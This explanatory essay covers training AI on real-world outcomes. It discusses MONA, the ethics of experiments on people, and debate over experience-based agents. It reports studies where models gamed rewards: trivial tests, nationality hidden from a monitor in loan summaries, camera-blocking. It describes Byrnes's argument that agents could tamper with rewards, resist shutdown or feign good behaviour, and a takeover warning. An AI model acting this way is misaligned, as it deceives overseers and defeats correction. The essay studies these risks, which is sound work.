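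Participants in the study were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on the participant's surroundings. This suggests that a reward for changing minds would favour some kinds of manipulation over others. But these are only correlations, and Gemini may have turned to fear and guilt mainly when participants were already resisting. Gemini was also not trained on these outcomes, so the study does not show what such training would teach.

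Akbulut and colleagues recommend measuring manipulation separately from its results. A developer who looked only at changes in belief would have seen little difference between the two versions of Gemini, although one used manipulative techniques more than three times as often.

### Rewarding steps that a judge approves in advance

Process-based supervision rewards each step that a judge endorses, regardless of the outcome. The fitness coach would earn a reward for a sensible training plan but not for the client's finishing time. It would gain nothing by recommending an inaccurate app, provided the judge noticed the inaccuracy. The best evidence that process-based supervision improves performance is still the mathematics research described earlier.

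Even when every step is judged, a model can learn to make later rewards easier to earn if training adds up the rewards for the whole task. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash write tests for a computer program and then write the program. A judge scored the tests for correctness, and the tests determined the program's score. Suppose thorough tests earn 0.9 and lead to a program that earns 0.5, while trivial tests earn 0.8 and lead to a program that earns 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trivial tests because their total is 1.8, compared with 1.4 for the thorough ones. In the experiment, Gemini learned to write correct but very simple tests that were easy to pass.

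MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, gives each step only its own reward:

*r* = *r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer recognizes as useful. In the example, MONA compares 0.9 with 0.8 and favours thorough tests. In the experiment, both methods used the same scores. The MONA model earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

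A second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to accept or reject it. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its rewrites, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality rarely flagged them. The MONA model was less accurate, but it did about as well as possible without using nationality, which the task was meant to prevent.

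In the third test, a puzzle, an agent should push one box into a hole but can score twice by first blocking a camera. Using the original experiment's data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that the agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time with ordinary training. With MONA, it never cheated and did the task correctly 99.9 per cent of the time. MONA's overseer in that experiment had perfect foresight. When Heath replaced it with one that had learned from examples, the best agent still never cheated but did the task correctly only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath attributes this to insufficient training, since the agent had 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original. It is therefore still unclear how much worse an agent does with an imperfect overseer.

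A model trained with MONA also misses good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. A model would be unlikely to learn such a move from a human overseer's approval. MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as flattering a user in one reply. Farquhar and colleagues developed it for future systems whose plans people may be unable to evaluate, and do not recommend it for current ones.

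In MONA, the overseer's approval must not depend on the consequences of the model's own actions. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval of each loan summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model would make from it, the model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. MONA therefore can't use a delayed outcome to reward the earlier steps that led to it. The overseer can still take a long time to judge a step, for example by commissioning research or opening a prediction market.

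### Leaving some causal paths out of the reward

Another approach still rewards outcomes but removes the benefit of influencing them in certain ways. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to specify a reward for, such as a user's preferences. A path-specific objective calculates the reward as though the agent's action had not affected the delicate part.

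The main example for the path-specific objective is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point and a short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. Ordinary training teaches the agent to push the person. With the path-specific objective, the agent calculates the value of the short route as though the person were still there, so it takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the agent will still use the short route.

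The fitness coach's reward could similarly measure success against each client's original goal. The score would then stay at 40 per cent even if the coach persuaded clients to aim for 70 minutes. But the coach would also get no reward for persuading an injured client to choose a safer goal.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, treating readers' interests as delicate. The readers' interests changed more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. They still changed because the simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations had some effect. The method removes the reward for changing people's interests but does not prevent side effects.

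It also requires the developer to decide in advance what to protect. The coach's developer, for example, might protect clients' goals but overlook the distances recorded by the app. The developer must also estimate how the protected thing would have changed without the model's influence. Experiments alone can't provide that estimate over several steps, so the developer needs further assumptions or a simulator.

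### Separating the forecast from the choice

A developer can instead train a model to predict consequences and leave the choice to a person. The model might tell a runner that one plan has a 55 per cent chance of reaching the goal and a 15 per cent chance of injury, while another has chances of 45 and 3 per cent. The developer still uses outcomes as the training signal, but rewards the model for accurate forecasts rather than for the runner's success. The model may still earn more reward by steering the runner towards a more predictable plan, unless the scoring rule prevents this.

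The person also has to ask about the right consequences. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who uses a prediction market to decide which loan summaries to approve. Traders might notice the applicant's nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was likely to succeed. The researchers did not test this arrangement, so the evidence for it is mostly theoretical.

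The main drawback of having a person decide from forecasts is that it is slow. A runner can choose between two plans, but nobody can consider forecasts for every step of an agent that takes thousands of steps a day. The decisions need not be worse, though. In the Wisconsin bail trial, the judge made fewer mistakes than the algorithm would have made alone.

### Do advance judgments bring back the old errors?

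Process-based supervision and MONA rely on judges who don't yet know how things will turn out, and outcomes were originally used because such judges make mistakes. For example, reviewers preferred the AI's research ideas before the ideas were carried out, but not afterward. The model can also influence what a judge expects, as happened with the shopping assistant that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate ratings. MONA would not have solved that problem, because the assistant can make a false claim about a television in a single step.

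Farquhar and colleagues respond that judging actions by their outcomes is riskier for future systems, because it rewards long chains of actions that nobody understands. They would keep advance approval and deal with single-step deception separately, by helping people better evaluate what a model does.

The experiments on each side are compatible because the shopping assistant's claims could not change a television's features, whereas the summaries in the loan task influenced the decision that determined their score. Outcomes are therefore safer as a reward when the model can improve them only by helping. An official race time comes closer to this than the distance recorded by an app the coach recommended, though even a race time would not reveal that the coach had turned beginners away.

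A developer could combine the two approaches by rewarding approved steps and using outcomes only to check the judges. If runners with highly rated plans did no better than others, the judges would need correcting. But repeatedly replacing judges until outcomes improved could select judges who approve of successful tricks, much as population-based training selected agents that made their own task easier. Checking the judges on plans written by human coaches would avoid this, but it would not show how well the judges rate plans that only an AI would think of.

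## When is it acceptable to experiment on people to obtain outcomes?

To find out which advice leads to better outcomes, a developer has to give different people different advice, preferably at random. Companies already run such tests on web pages and messages. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* says that social media users rarely know about these tests and that the risk is usually minimal. Outcome training can be riskier because the outcome may be someone's health or savings, and harm may appear only after thousands more people have received the same advice. A language model may also try advice that no one on staff has read, and it keeps what it learned in its weights, whereas a company can discard a web page that does badly.

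### Hidden posts on Facebook

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some posts from the News Feeds of 689,003 users to test whether emotions spread between friends online. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), of Facebook and Cornell University, describe the experiment. Some users saw fewer posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative words. Control groups had posts hidden at random. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly more negatively, using about one fewer positive word per thousand. The average effect was tiny, but the experiment measured words rather than mental health, so it doesn't rule out serious effects on a few vulnerable people.

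Facebook treated users' acceptance of its Data Use Policy, which everyone accepts when opening an account, as informed consent. Cornell's ethics board decided that the project was outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* reports that the outcry focused on the lack of real consent and of meaningful outside review. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Facebook later admitted that it had conducted the study in the wrong way, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

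### Secret AI debaters on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions and award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that they answered 1,061 posts, choosing at random among three kinds of reply. They analysed the 478 posts that users had not since deleted.

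| Who wrote the comment | Share of comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Human users | 3% |
| AI models that read only the post | 17% |
| AI models that also received the poster's inferred age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% |
| GPT-4o, trained on past comments that had earned deltas | 9% |

Training on past outcomes did not make the AI more persuasive here, but the other two groups used a mixture of models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. The comparison with humans is also unfair, because the AI's advantage may have come partly from lying. Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes instructions that allowed the AI to invent a persona and past experiences. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that some accounts posed as a rape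 victim or a trauma counsellor.

The researchers read every comment before posting it, but they did not ask users or moderators for permission, and the forum's rules banned AI-generated comments. A university ethics committee had advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that this advice was not binding. The researchers also used an AI to profile users and falsely told it that those users had given informed consent.

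After the researchers revealed the experiment, Reddit banned their accounts and announced legal demands. The moderators said the university had formally warned the lead investigator. The researchers apologized and decided not to publish. The university at first called the risks minimal. Swissinfo reports that it later said the researchers were responsible because the lead researcher had left before the study began. An ethics committee gives participants little protection if researchers can ignore its advice and a change of job can leave nobody overseeing the project.

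### The case for consent and independent review

Many critics of both studies argue that researchers should obtain informed consent and independent review before experimenting on people. Consent lets people decide which risks to take, and reviewers can judge those risks without a stake in the results. Secret experiments can also harm people who don't take part. Retraction Watch quotes Sara Gilbert of Cornell, who asked whether members of r/ChangeMyView would still trust that they were talking to people.

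The usual objection to telling people about an experiment is that they behave differently when they know what it is about. Researchers sometimes tell participants that they are in a study but reveal its exact purpose only afterwards. The problem is often smaller when training on outcomes, because a company can tell users that its advice varies without saying which version they received, as in a drug trial.

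A developer can sometimes avoid a live experiment. For example, OpenAI tested how persuasive its models were using a downloaded copy of the subreddit r/ChangeMyView, but the copy cannot show whether a new reply would have changed the original poster's mind.

### Is a test worse than an untested change?

Companies, schools and hospitals often change how they treat everyone without asking them. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) argue that testing two such changes against each other should be no more objectionable than imposing either one, provided both are acceptable and neither is clearly better. In 16 studies with 5,873 people, each participant rated one of three decisions: giving everyone option A, giving everyone option B, or randomly assigning people to A or B to find out which works better.

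People often objected more to a test comparing two options than to either option, a pattern that Meyer and colleagues call the A/B effect. In a scenario about retirement plans, 19 per cent objected to each option and 37 per cent to the test. The effect didn't appear in every scenario. For basic income, 21 per cent objected to one option, 19 per cent to the other and 22 per cent to the test.

Participants were also inconsistent about consent. In the four studies whose comments the researchers analysed, 18 per cent of people who read about a test complained about the lack of consent or notice. Fewer than 1 per cent of those who read about a change applied to everyone did so, although neither description mentioned consent.

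*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) offers another explanation for the A/B effect. Suppose 30 per cent of people can't eat dairy and a different 30 per cent can't eat peanuts. Serving everyone a dairy dessert is unacceptable to 30 per cent, and so is serving everyone a peanut dessert, but assigning the two at random is unacceptable to 60 per cent, even if nobody minds experiments. The fair comparison for a test is therefore the option each person likes less. In Dietvorst and colleagues' estimates for seven of the nine scenarios, the average rating was 3.48 out of 5 for the tests and 3.44 for the less-liked option.

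Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, had 1,955 people rate the decisions to adopt one option, adopt another, or run a test comparing the two. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the test lower than the option they liked less. But while 44 per cent ranked the test worst, 37 per cent ranked it best.

Later studies have not settled the dispute. *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023) reports seven replications with 5,200 people that found no common pattern of aversion. *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) replies that the one direct replication did find the effect, and that the other six changed so many details at once that they can't show why it was absent. In *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled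 trials* (Vogt, Heck and colleagues), 28 to 57 per cent of participants, depending on the scenario, rated a medical trial below both treatments, while 6 to 35 per cent rated it above both.

These surveys measure opinions about invented cases, so they can't establish whether an experiment is right. The argument about untested changes doesn't depend on them. If an organization could properly give everyone either option, and nobody knows which is better, assigning the options at random exposes people to no greater expected risk than giving everyone the same one. In a talk of the same name, Meyer (2019) argues that organizations with captive audiences, such as health systems and schools, often have an ethical obligation to experiment.

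But this argument covers only part of outcome training. A model that explores may give advice that no responsible company would give everyone, or that already looks worse than its usual answer. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that many ethicists would consider it unethical for a trial to give people a treatment known to be inferior to standard care.

### Lighter consent when the risk is low

Some medical ethicists would relax consent requirements for certain low-risk comparisons in a learning health system, which continually studies its own care to improve it. Faden, Kass and colleagues argue in *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System* that the line between research and ordinary care is unclear. Because only research faces heavy oversight, organizations have an incentive to design projects so that they don't count as research. The framework's seven obligations, listed in *Accommodating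 quality and service improvement research within existing ethical principles*, include giving each patient the best clinical care, avoiding non-clinical risks and burdens, reducing health inequalities, and continuing to learn.

Faden, Beauchamp and Kass later wrote that randomizing patients without written consent will often be unethical, but that some comparisons could use a simpler consent process or none (*Quote*, The Incidental Economist). Relaxing consent this way would require a mature system with strong ethical oversight, and Newswise reports that the three knew of no system with fully developed safeguards.

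The case for experimenting on people is strongest when doctors already choose between accepted treatments out of habit. *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research* describes trials of those treatments as replacing an arbitrary choice with a random one. Avoiding such trials can also cause harm. *Exception from Informed Consent and Waiver of Informed Consent* cites preventable cardiac arrests that went unnoticed in ordinary emergency care until a trial called PREOXI.

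Other duties to patients still apply when consent is lighter. According to *Genomic testing in healthcare*, Kass and Faden expect health systems to involve patients, tell them what research is under way and put the results into practice. A company that withheld its results and used them only to improve its own model would not meet that standard.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the main rules on research with people, known as the Common Rule, cover research that federal agencies conduct or fund. Verma noted that they did not bind Facebook, a private company. A company that tests advice with its own money, outside medicine, may therefore need no ethics review, though consumer-protection law still forbids deceptive practices. Where the Common Rule applies, an ethics board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the research would be impracticable without the waiver, and the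 waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare. The Food and Drug Administration has a similar waiver for minimal-risk clinical investigations.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation applies to companies as well as universities. As adopted in 2016, it requires them to have a legal basis for using personal data and generally bars them from reusing it for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. A bank that holds repayment records to manage loans can't simply pass them to a chatbot developer for training. The regulation gives scientific research more freedom to reuse data, but it is unclear when training a commercial model counts as research. People can withdraw their consent at any time, but this doesn't make earlier use of their data unlawful.

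The EU's AI Act also restricts the experiment itself. It bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans cover effects as well as aims, so a company could break them unintentionally if training taught its model to manipulate users.

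The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows companies to test some high-risk systems in the real world before putting them on the market. The companies need an approved plan and participants' informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Testing can last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to six more. Participants can leave at any time and ask the company to delete their data. These rules don't cover every experiment with a product already in use.

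An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment did not postpone the bans on manipulation and exploitation, which have applied since February 2025. The testing rules are in a separate chapter from the postponed duties, but they cover only high-risk systems, so it is less clear whether they apply before December 2027.

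### Advice for people in debt

Suppose a company's chatbot advises people who have several debts, and the company records who defaults within a year. The chatbot currently tells everyone to pay off the debt with the highest interest rate first, and 10 per cent of them default. The company wants to compare this with paying off the smallest debt first, which some human advisers recommend. The chatbot's model has also generated a new strategy of stopping payments to one lender in order to force a settlement.

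Under a strict consent rule, the company would explain the experiment, obtain independent approval, and keep giving the current advice to anyone who declined. The main drawback is that people who agree may differ from those who don't, so the results may not apply to everyone.

The argument about untested changes supports comparing the two established methods, since the company could recommend either to everyone. It doesn't support testing the settlement strategy, which could leave users with court claims and damaged credit records.

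Whether lighter consent is acceptable depends on what counts as low risk. Default is a serious harm, but most of the risk comes from the debts themselves. If experts expect the two established methods to differ by at most one percentage point, random assignment adds at most one point to a user's 10 per cent risk of default. It makes sense to count only this added risk because users would receive one of the methods anyway, but the experiment may show that the experts' estimate was wrong. Independent review, clear notice and an easy way to opt out therefore seem reasonable for comparing the established methods, while the settlement strategy needs explicit consent and a limit on how many people receive it.

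**Stopping rules** have to allow for the delay before outcomes are known. Suppose 1,000 people join each month, half receive the settlement strategy, and it raises their default rate from 10 to 15 per cent. By the time the company knows the first users' results, 6,000 people have received the strategy, which could lead to 300 additional defaults. By the same calculation as for the trial in Kenya, about 680 people in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the harm. Pausing the trial at that number until the results arrive would limit the additional defaults to about 34. Court claims would be a more useful early warning than missed payments, which are a deliberate part of the strategy.

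**Withdrawal** is difficult after a model has trained on someone's data, because deleting the record does not remove its influence on the model's weights. The surest way to remove that influence is to retrain from a version of the model that never trained on the record. The delay helps because users can have the whole year to withdraw before their outcomes enter training.

Withdrawals can also hide harm. If 150 of 1,000 people who receive the settlement strategy default, and half of those 150 withdraw, the remaining records show 75 defaults among 925 people, or about 8 per cent, which would make the strategy look better than the current advice. The company should at least count withdrawals in each group and treat a large difference as a warning.

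The harm from exploration falls mainly on the first users, while later users and the company get most of the benefit. The company could compensate the people who are harmed, but it can't tell who they are. Of the 680 people who receive the settlement strategy, about 102 would default, including 68 who would have defaulted anyway. To be sure of reaching the other 34, the company would have to compensate all 102. People who can't afford a human adviser also have little real choice about taking part unless the company still offers its ordinary advice to those who refuse.

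## Should AI agents learn mainly from real-world experience?

An agent that kept learning from everyone it advised would in effect constantly run trials like the one on debt. In a 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, nevertheless argue that AI should develop in this direction. They predict that agents will learn mainly from the results of their own actions, and that this experience will eventually far exceed the human writing that language models learn from.

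### The case for experience

Silver and Sutton argue that human data and human judgment both limit what a model can learn. They believe developers have used, or soon will use, most of the writing that could still improve a strong model, and they point out that human writing can't contain discoveries nobody has made. A model rewarded for experts' approval can't learn a strategy that experts underrate, and it may inherit their errors. For example, a model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and it could have corrected this only by testing its ideas against the world.

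One of Silver and Sutton's main examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 human proofs, generated 100 million more by trial and error, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the computer checked each proof without waiting for a real-world outcome. Forecasting is closer to what they propose. Mantic's system outperformed every human in the Metaculus Cup using models that had first learned from human writing. Human data therefore doesn't seem to prevent a model from surpassing people.

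The agents in the essay would work towards a goal for months or years, sometimes accepting a short-term loss for a later gain. A health assistant could track someone's sleep and exercise, for example, and a science agent could run experiments in a laboratory. Rewards could come from exam results, energy use, profits or almost anything else measurable. People's opinions would still count as grounded rewards if they described a consequence, such as how a cake tasted to someone who ate it, rather than an expert's judgement from reading the recipe.

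A single fixed measure would not let users choose what the agent does, so Silver and Sutton suggest a second neural network that selects and combines measures:

1. The user states a goal, such as getting fitter.
2. The reward network turns measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into one number.
3. The agent learns to increase that number.
4. The user occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the reward network.

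As an invented example, suppose the reward is 0.8 × steps + 0.2 × sleep, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A plan of long daily runs scores 0.9 for steps and 0.4 for sleep, so its reward is 0.80. A gentler plan scores 0.6 for steps and 0.8 for sleep, so its reward is 0.64. If the user complains of exhaustion and the weights change to 0.4 for steps and 0.6 for sleep, the gentler plan's reward rises to 0.72 and the running plan's falls to 0.60. A single complaint can therefore change what the agent learns from months of daily measurements.

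Silver and Sutton acknowledge that learning from real-world experience will increase some risks. People would have fewer opportunities to intervene in what an agent does over a long period, and an agent that moved away from human ways of thinking could be harder to understand. But they also expect three safety benefits. First, an agent that keeps learning can adapt when equipment breaks or society changes, and can notice when it is causing distress. Second, its reward can be corrected. If an agent told to make paperclips began using up the world's resources, signs of human concern could change its reward in time, though Silver and Sutton say perfect alignment is not guaranteed. Third, physical experience takes time, as when a new drug needs real trials, and this may limit how fast AI can improve itself.

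### Would the correction work?

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn mainly from real-world experience but argues that the plan for directing it would fail. An agent rewarded for the user's steps and sleep could attach the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker and drug the user, or force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching the agent off. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. Changing how much each measure counts doesn't help if every combination rewards something harmful, and adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to manipulate or coerce the user.

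Byrnes quotes Silver saying on a podcast that a system responsive to human distress would change course as soon as its paperclips began to upset people. Silver added that he did not claim to have the answers and that the problem needed an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that an agent could earn a reward for avoiding human distress by suppressing the signs of it. Experiments have already produced milder versions of this problem, such as the therapy chatbot that learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the few simulated users who rewarded it.

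Even a perfect reward might not produce the intended goals. The agents Byrnes describes choose between plans using a learned value function, because the reward arrives only after they act. Training makes the value function match the reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ for a plan the agent has never tried. Usually the agent tries the plan, receives a disappointing reward and corrects its estimate. The correction comes too late if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its own reward.

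Byrnes compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug even though taking it would feel good. Some people with an alcohol problem change their own reward to match their goals by taking disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. This is sensible for the person, but a developer who relies on the reward to control an agent would not want the agent to change its own reward.

Developers normally deal with bad behaviour by stopping the model, changing the reward and training again, as Cursor did when Composer avoided difficult edits. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time and to yield profitable products. This approach would fail once an agent could plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle, because it could then behave well until it was able to prevent anyone from stopping it. A less capable agent might try this and get caught, but developers might train away the visible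 signs and conclude they had solved the problem.

This part of the argument is about future agents and rests on reasoning rather than experiments. Byrnes thinks that some reward function would probably make an agent care about people, but that nobody yet knows what it is. He considers MONA, which rewards only steps an overseer approves in advance, too limiting because it would rule out the long-term strategies beyond human understanding that Silver and Sutton hope for.

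### Do language models have the same problem?

Byrnes thinks today's language models are less dangerous in this respect because they learn most of their behaviour by predicting human writing. A model that learns when people write "thank you" will write it in the same situations, so it picks up much of people's ordinary kindness. An agent that learns only from rewards doesn't pick up kindness by watching people. If it sees someone queue for ice cream, it learns that queuing is one way to get ice cream. It has no reason to queue unless it wants some, or to wait its turn if pushing in works better. Most people care about others and want to follow norms, which Byrnes attributes to innate rewards that scientists don't understand well enough to copy.

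This distinction matters for most of the systems described so far, because they began as language models and outcome training only adjusted them. No one knows how much outcome training they can take before the influence of human writing weakens. Byrnes sees small but growing amounts of ruthless behaviour in language models as developers add more reinforcement learning.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is more worried about the near future. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The concern is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Other experts may weigh the same evidence differently. Grounded rewards would help where graders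 are easy to fool, but a step count or an exam result is also a score that models could learn to game.

### Must developers solve reward hacking first?

In the discussion below Byrnes's post, one commenter doubts that agents could become extremely capable while still gaming their rewards. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, learned in games that offered no way to cheat. An AI that does research and is rewarded for its papers might learn to write papers that look good but are wrong. Its progress would then stall until developers solved reward hacking, and the solution might also help make the AI safe.

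Byrnes replies that a developer could get around the problem with a reward button. A user might tell an agent to earn $1 billion, then press the button only after receiving the money and checking how the agent earned it. The reward would depend on a delayed outcome, and nobody would have to define good business decisions in advance. The agent could become very profitable before it was capable of seizing the button. Byrnes doesn't think the button would work for research on AI safety, because people might press it for a persuasive but mistaken argument and never discover the mistake.

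The commenter objects that waiting for people to check results would lose most of the value of automation. One press per project would also give very little information, so the method needs algorithms that learn far more from each result than current ones do. Byrnes expects researchers to find them, since people learn from rare successes within a lifetime.

Another commenter argues that the outcome depends on when the usual fixes for reward hacking stop working. If they fail before AI can automate AI research, companies will have to invest in better ones. If they last until AI is well beyond that point, AI could do much of the safety research itself. The dangerous case is when AI can automate capabilities research but not safety research. A respondent questions whether companies would invest in better fixes, because they have kept releasing unsafe systems despite earlier failures.

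### Agents that became less safe with experience

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harmless experience can make an agent more dangerous. The researchers gave seven language models ordinary tasks on websites or in a simulated household. After each task, the system stored a short lesson in memory, and at each step of a new task the agent received the three most relevant lessons. The models' weights did not change. The researchers then asked the agents to do harmful things and measured how often they complied.

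All seven models complied more often on all three safety tests when given lessons from a fixed set of harmless tasks, with increases of 1.8 to 14 percentage points. In a second version, the agents kept adding lessons as they worked. The researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length to check whether longer prompts alone were responsible. The results below are for harmful tasks in a web browser.

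| Model | Complied before gaining experience | With experience | With longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The increase for Claude alone could be due to chance, but the pattern across models is hard to explain that way. Supplying more lessons at a time made GPT-4o less safe. Compliance rose early in the household tests and did not return to its original level. Runs of more than 800 steps showed further decline.

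The lessons described how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them. For example, a lesson about lighting a stove is harmless by itself but could help with a request to start a fire. Some of the apparent loss of safety was a gain in competence. In 18 to 39 per cent of the household cases that went from safe to unsafe, depending on the model, the agent had been safe before only because it had failed, and the lessons mainly helped it format its commands correctly.

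Zhao and colleagues also added lessons from 50 harmful tasks. When these lessons described carrying out the tasks, GPT-4o became steadily less safe. Lessons about refusing largely prevented the increase in compliance with harmful requests, even when mixed with the others, but they also made the agent refuse too often, so it succeeded less at ordinary tasks.

These results are evidence against assuming that an agent will become safer simply by gaining experience. They don't fully test Silver and Sutton's proposal, in which people's concern would adjust the reward. The lessons about refusal are the nearest equivalent, and they improved safety but had a drawback. The results also don't confirm Byrnes's main fear, since the agents did not deceive anyone or resist correction. They do show that a language model's learned caution can weaken without any change to its weights. The results don't test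 whether training the weights on the same harmless tasks would have a larger effect.

### Learning without acting

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues instead propose a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own in the world. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both parts would include uncertainty estimates in their output. The system could help human scientists and check other AI systems by blocking an agent's action if the estimated probability of harm was too high.

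A system like this could still learn from delayed outcomes, because past events can show which theories predict well. It would not be rewarded for changing the world, provided its training did not reward forecasts for influencing events. But people or other systems would have to carry out any new experiments it suggested. Someone could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and following the answers.

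Using it as a safeguard would require very accurate estimates of small probabilities. If an agent took 1,000 actions a day and each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful action would be almost 10 per cent a day.

### A company that wants to do without human data

Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London, Fortune (2026) reported in January. In April, the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). This was Europe's largest ever seed round (the first main stage of investment in a start-up). Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investment programme, is contributing money and access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. In June, the company agreed to use Google Cloud's computing power (Adshead,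 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*).

The essay describes agents that learn mainly from experience, but Ineffable is going further. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, its investors Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that uses no human data and would rediscover language and science for itself. As evidence, they cite AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games and reached a rating above 5,000, while the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol was rated about 3,700.

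That comparison exaggerates the benefit of removing human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better design. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), by Silver and colleagues, includes a closer comparison between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm and type of network but started from human games. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 and Master 4,858. Go also has fixed rules and a clear winner, while the reward for inventing a medicine is much harder to define.

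Neither Huang and Lin's announcement nor Sovereign AI's explains how the company would make a superlearner safe. Silver's most detailed public proposal is still the adjustable reward in the essay. If Byrnes is right that language models are fairly considerate because they learn from human writing, a system trained without it would depend entirely on that reward.

### Does the real world slow AI down?

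The superlearner would learn in what Huang and Lin call "a world built to teach it", and Fast AI Jobs lists a vacancy at the company for a *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes*. If much of the superlearner's experience comes from simulations, physical delays will limit it less than Silver and Sutton's third safety benefit suggests. Silver and Sutton also recommend that agents learn to predict the consequences of their actions and use the predictions to plan.

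How much accurate prediction speeds up research depends on how many experiments must still be run one after another. Suppose a project needs 100 experiments in sequence, each taking a day to plan and a day to run, for a total of 200 days. An AI that plans instantly cuts this to 100 days, but can't go any faster while it still has to run every experiment. If it can also replace 90 of the experiments with accurate predictions, the project takes ten days.

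Waiting for real-world outcomes, such as patients' recovery, has never slowed AI research much, because most of its experiments run on computers. LM2LM, the project that trained a model to improve language models, needed only one real run for every 123 proposals. Learning methods can improve in simulation too. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, including Silver, had a computer develop a learning rule from the experience of many simulated agents. The rule outperformed those designed by people on a standard set of Atari games. Oh now leads reinforcement learning at Ineffable. Computing power still limits this kind of research.

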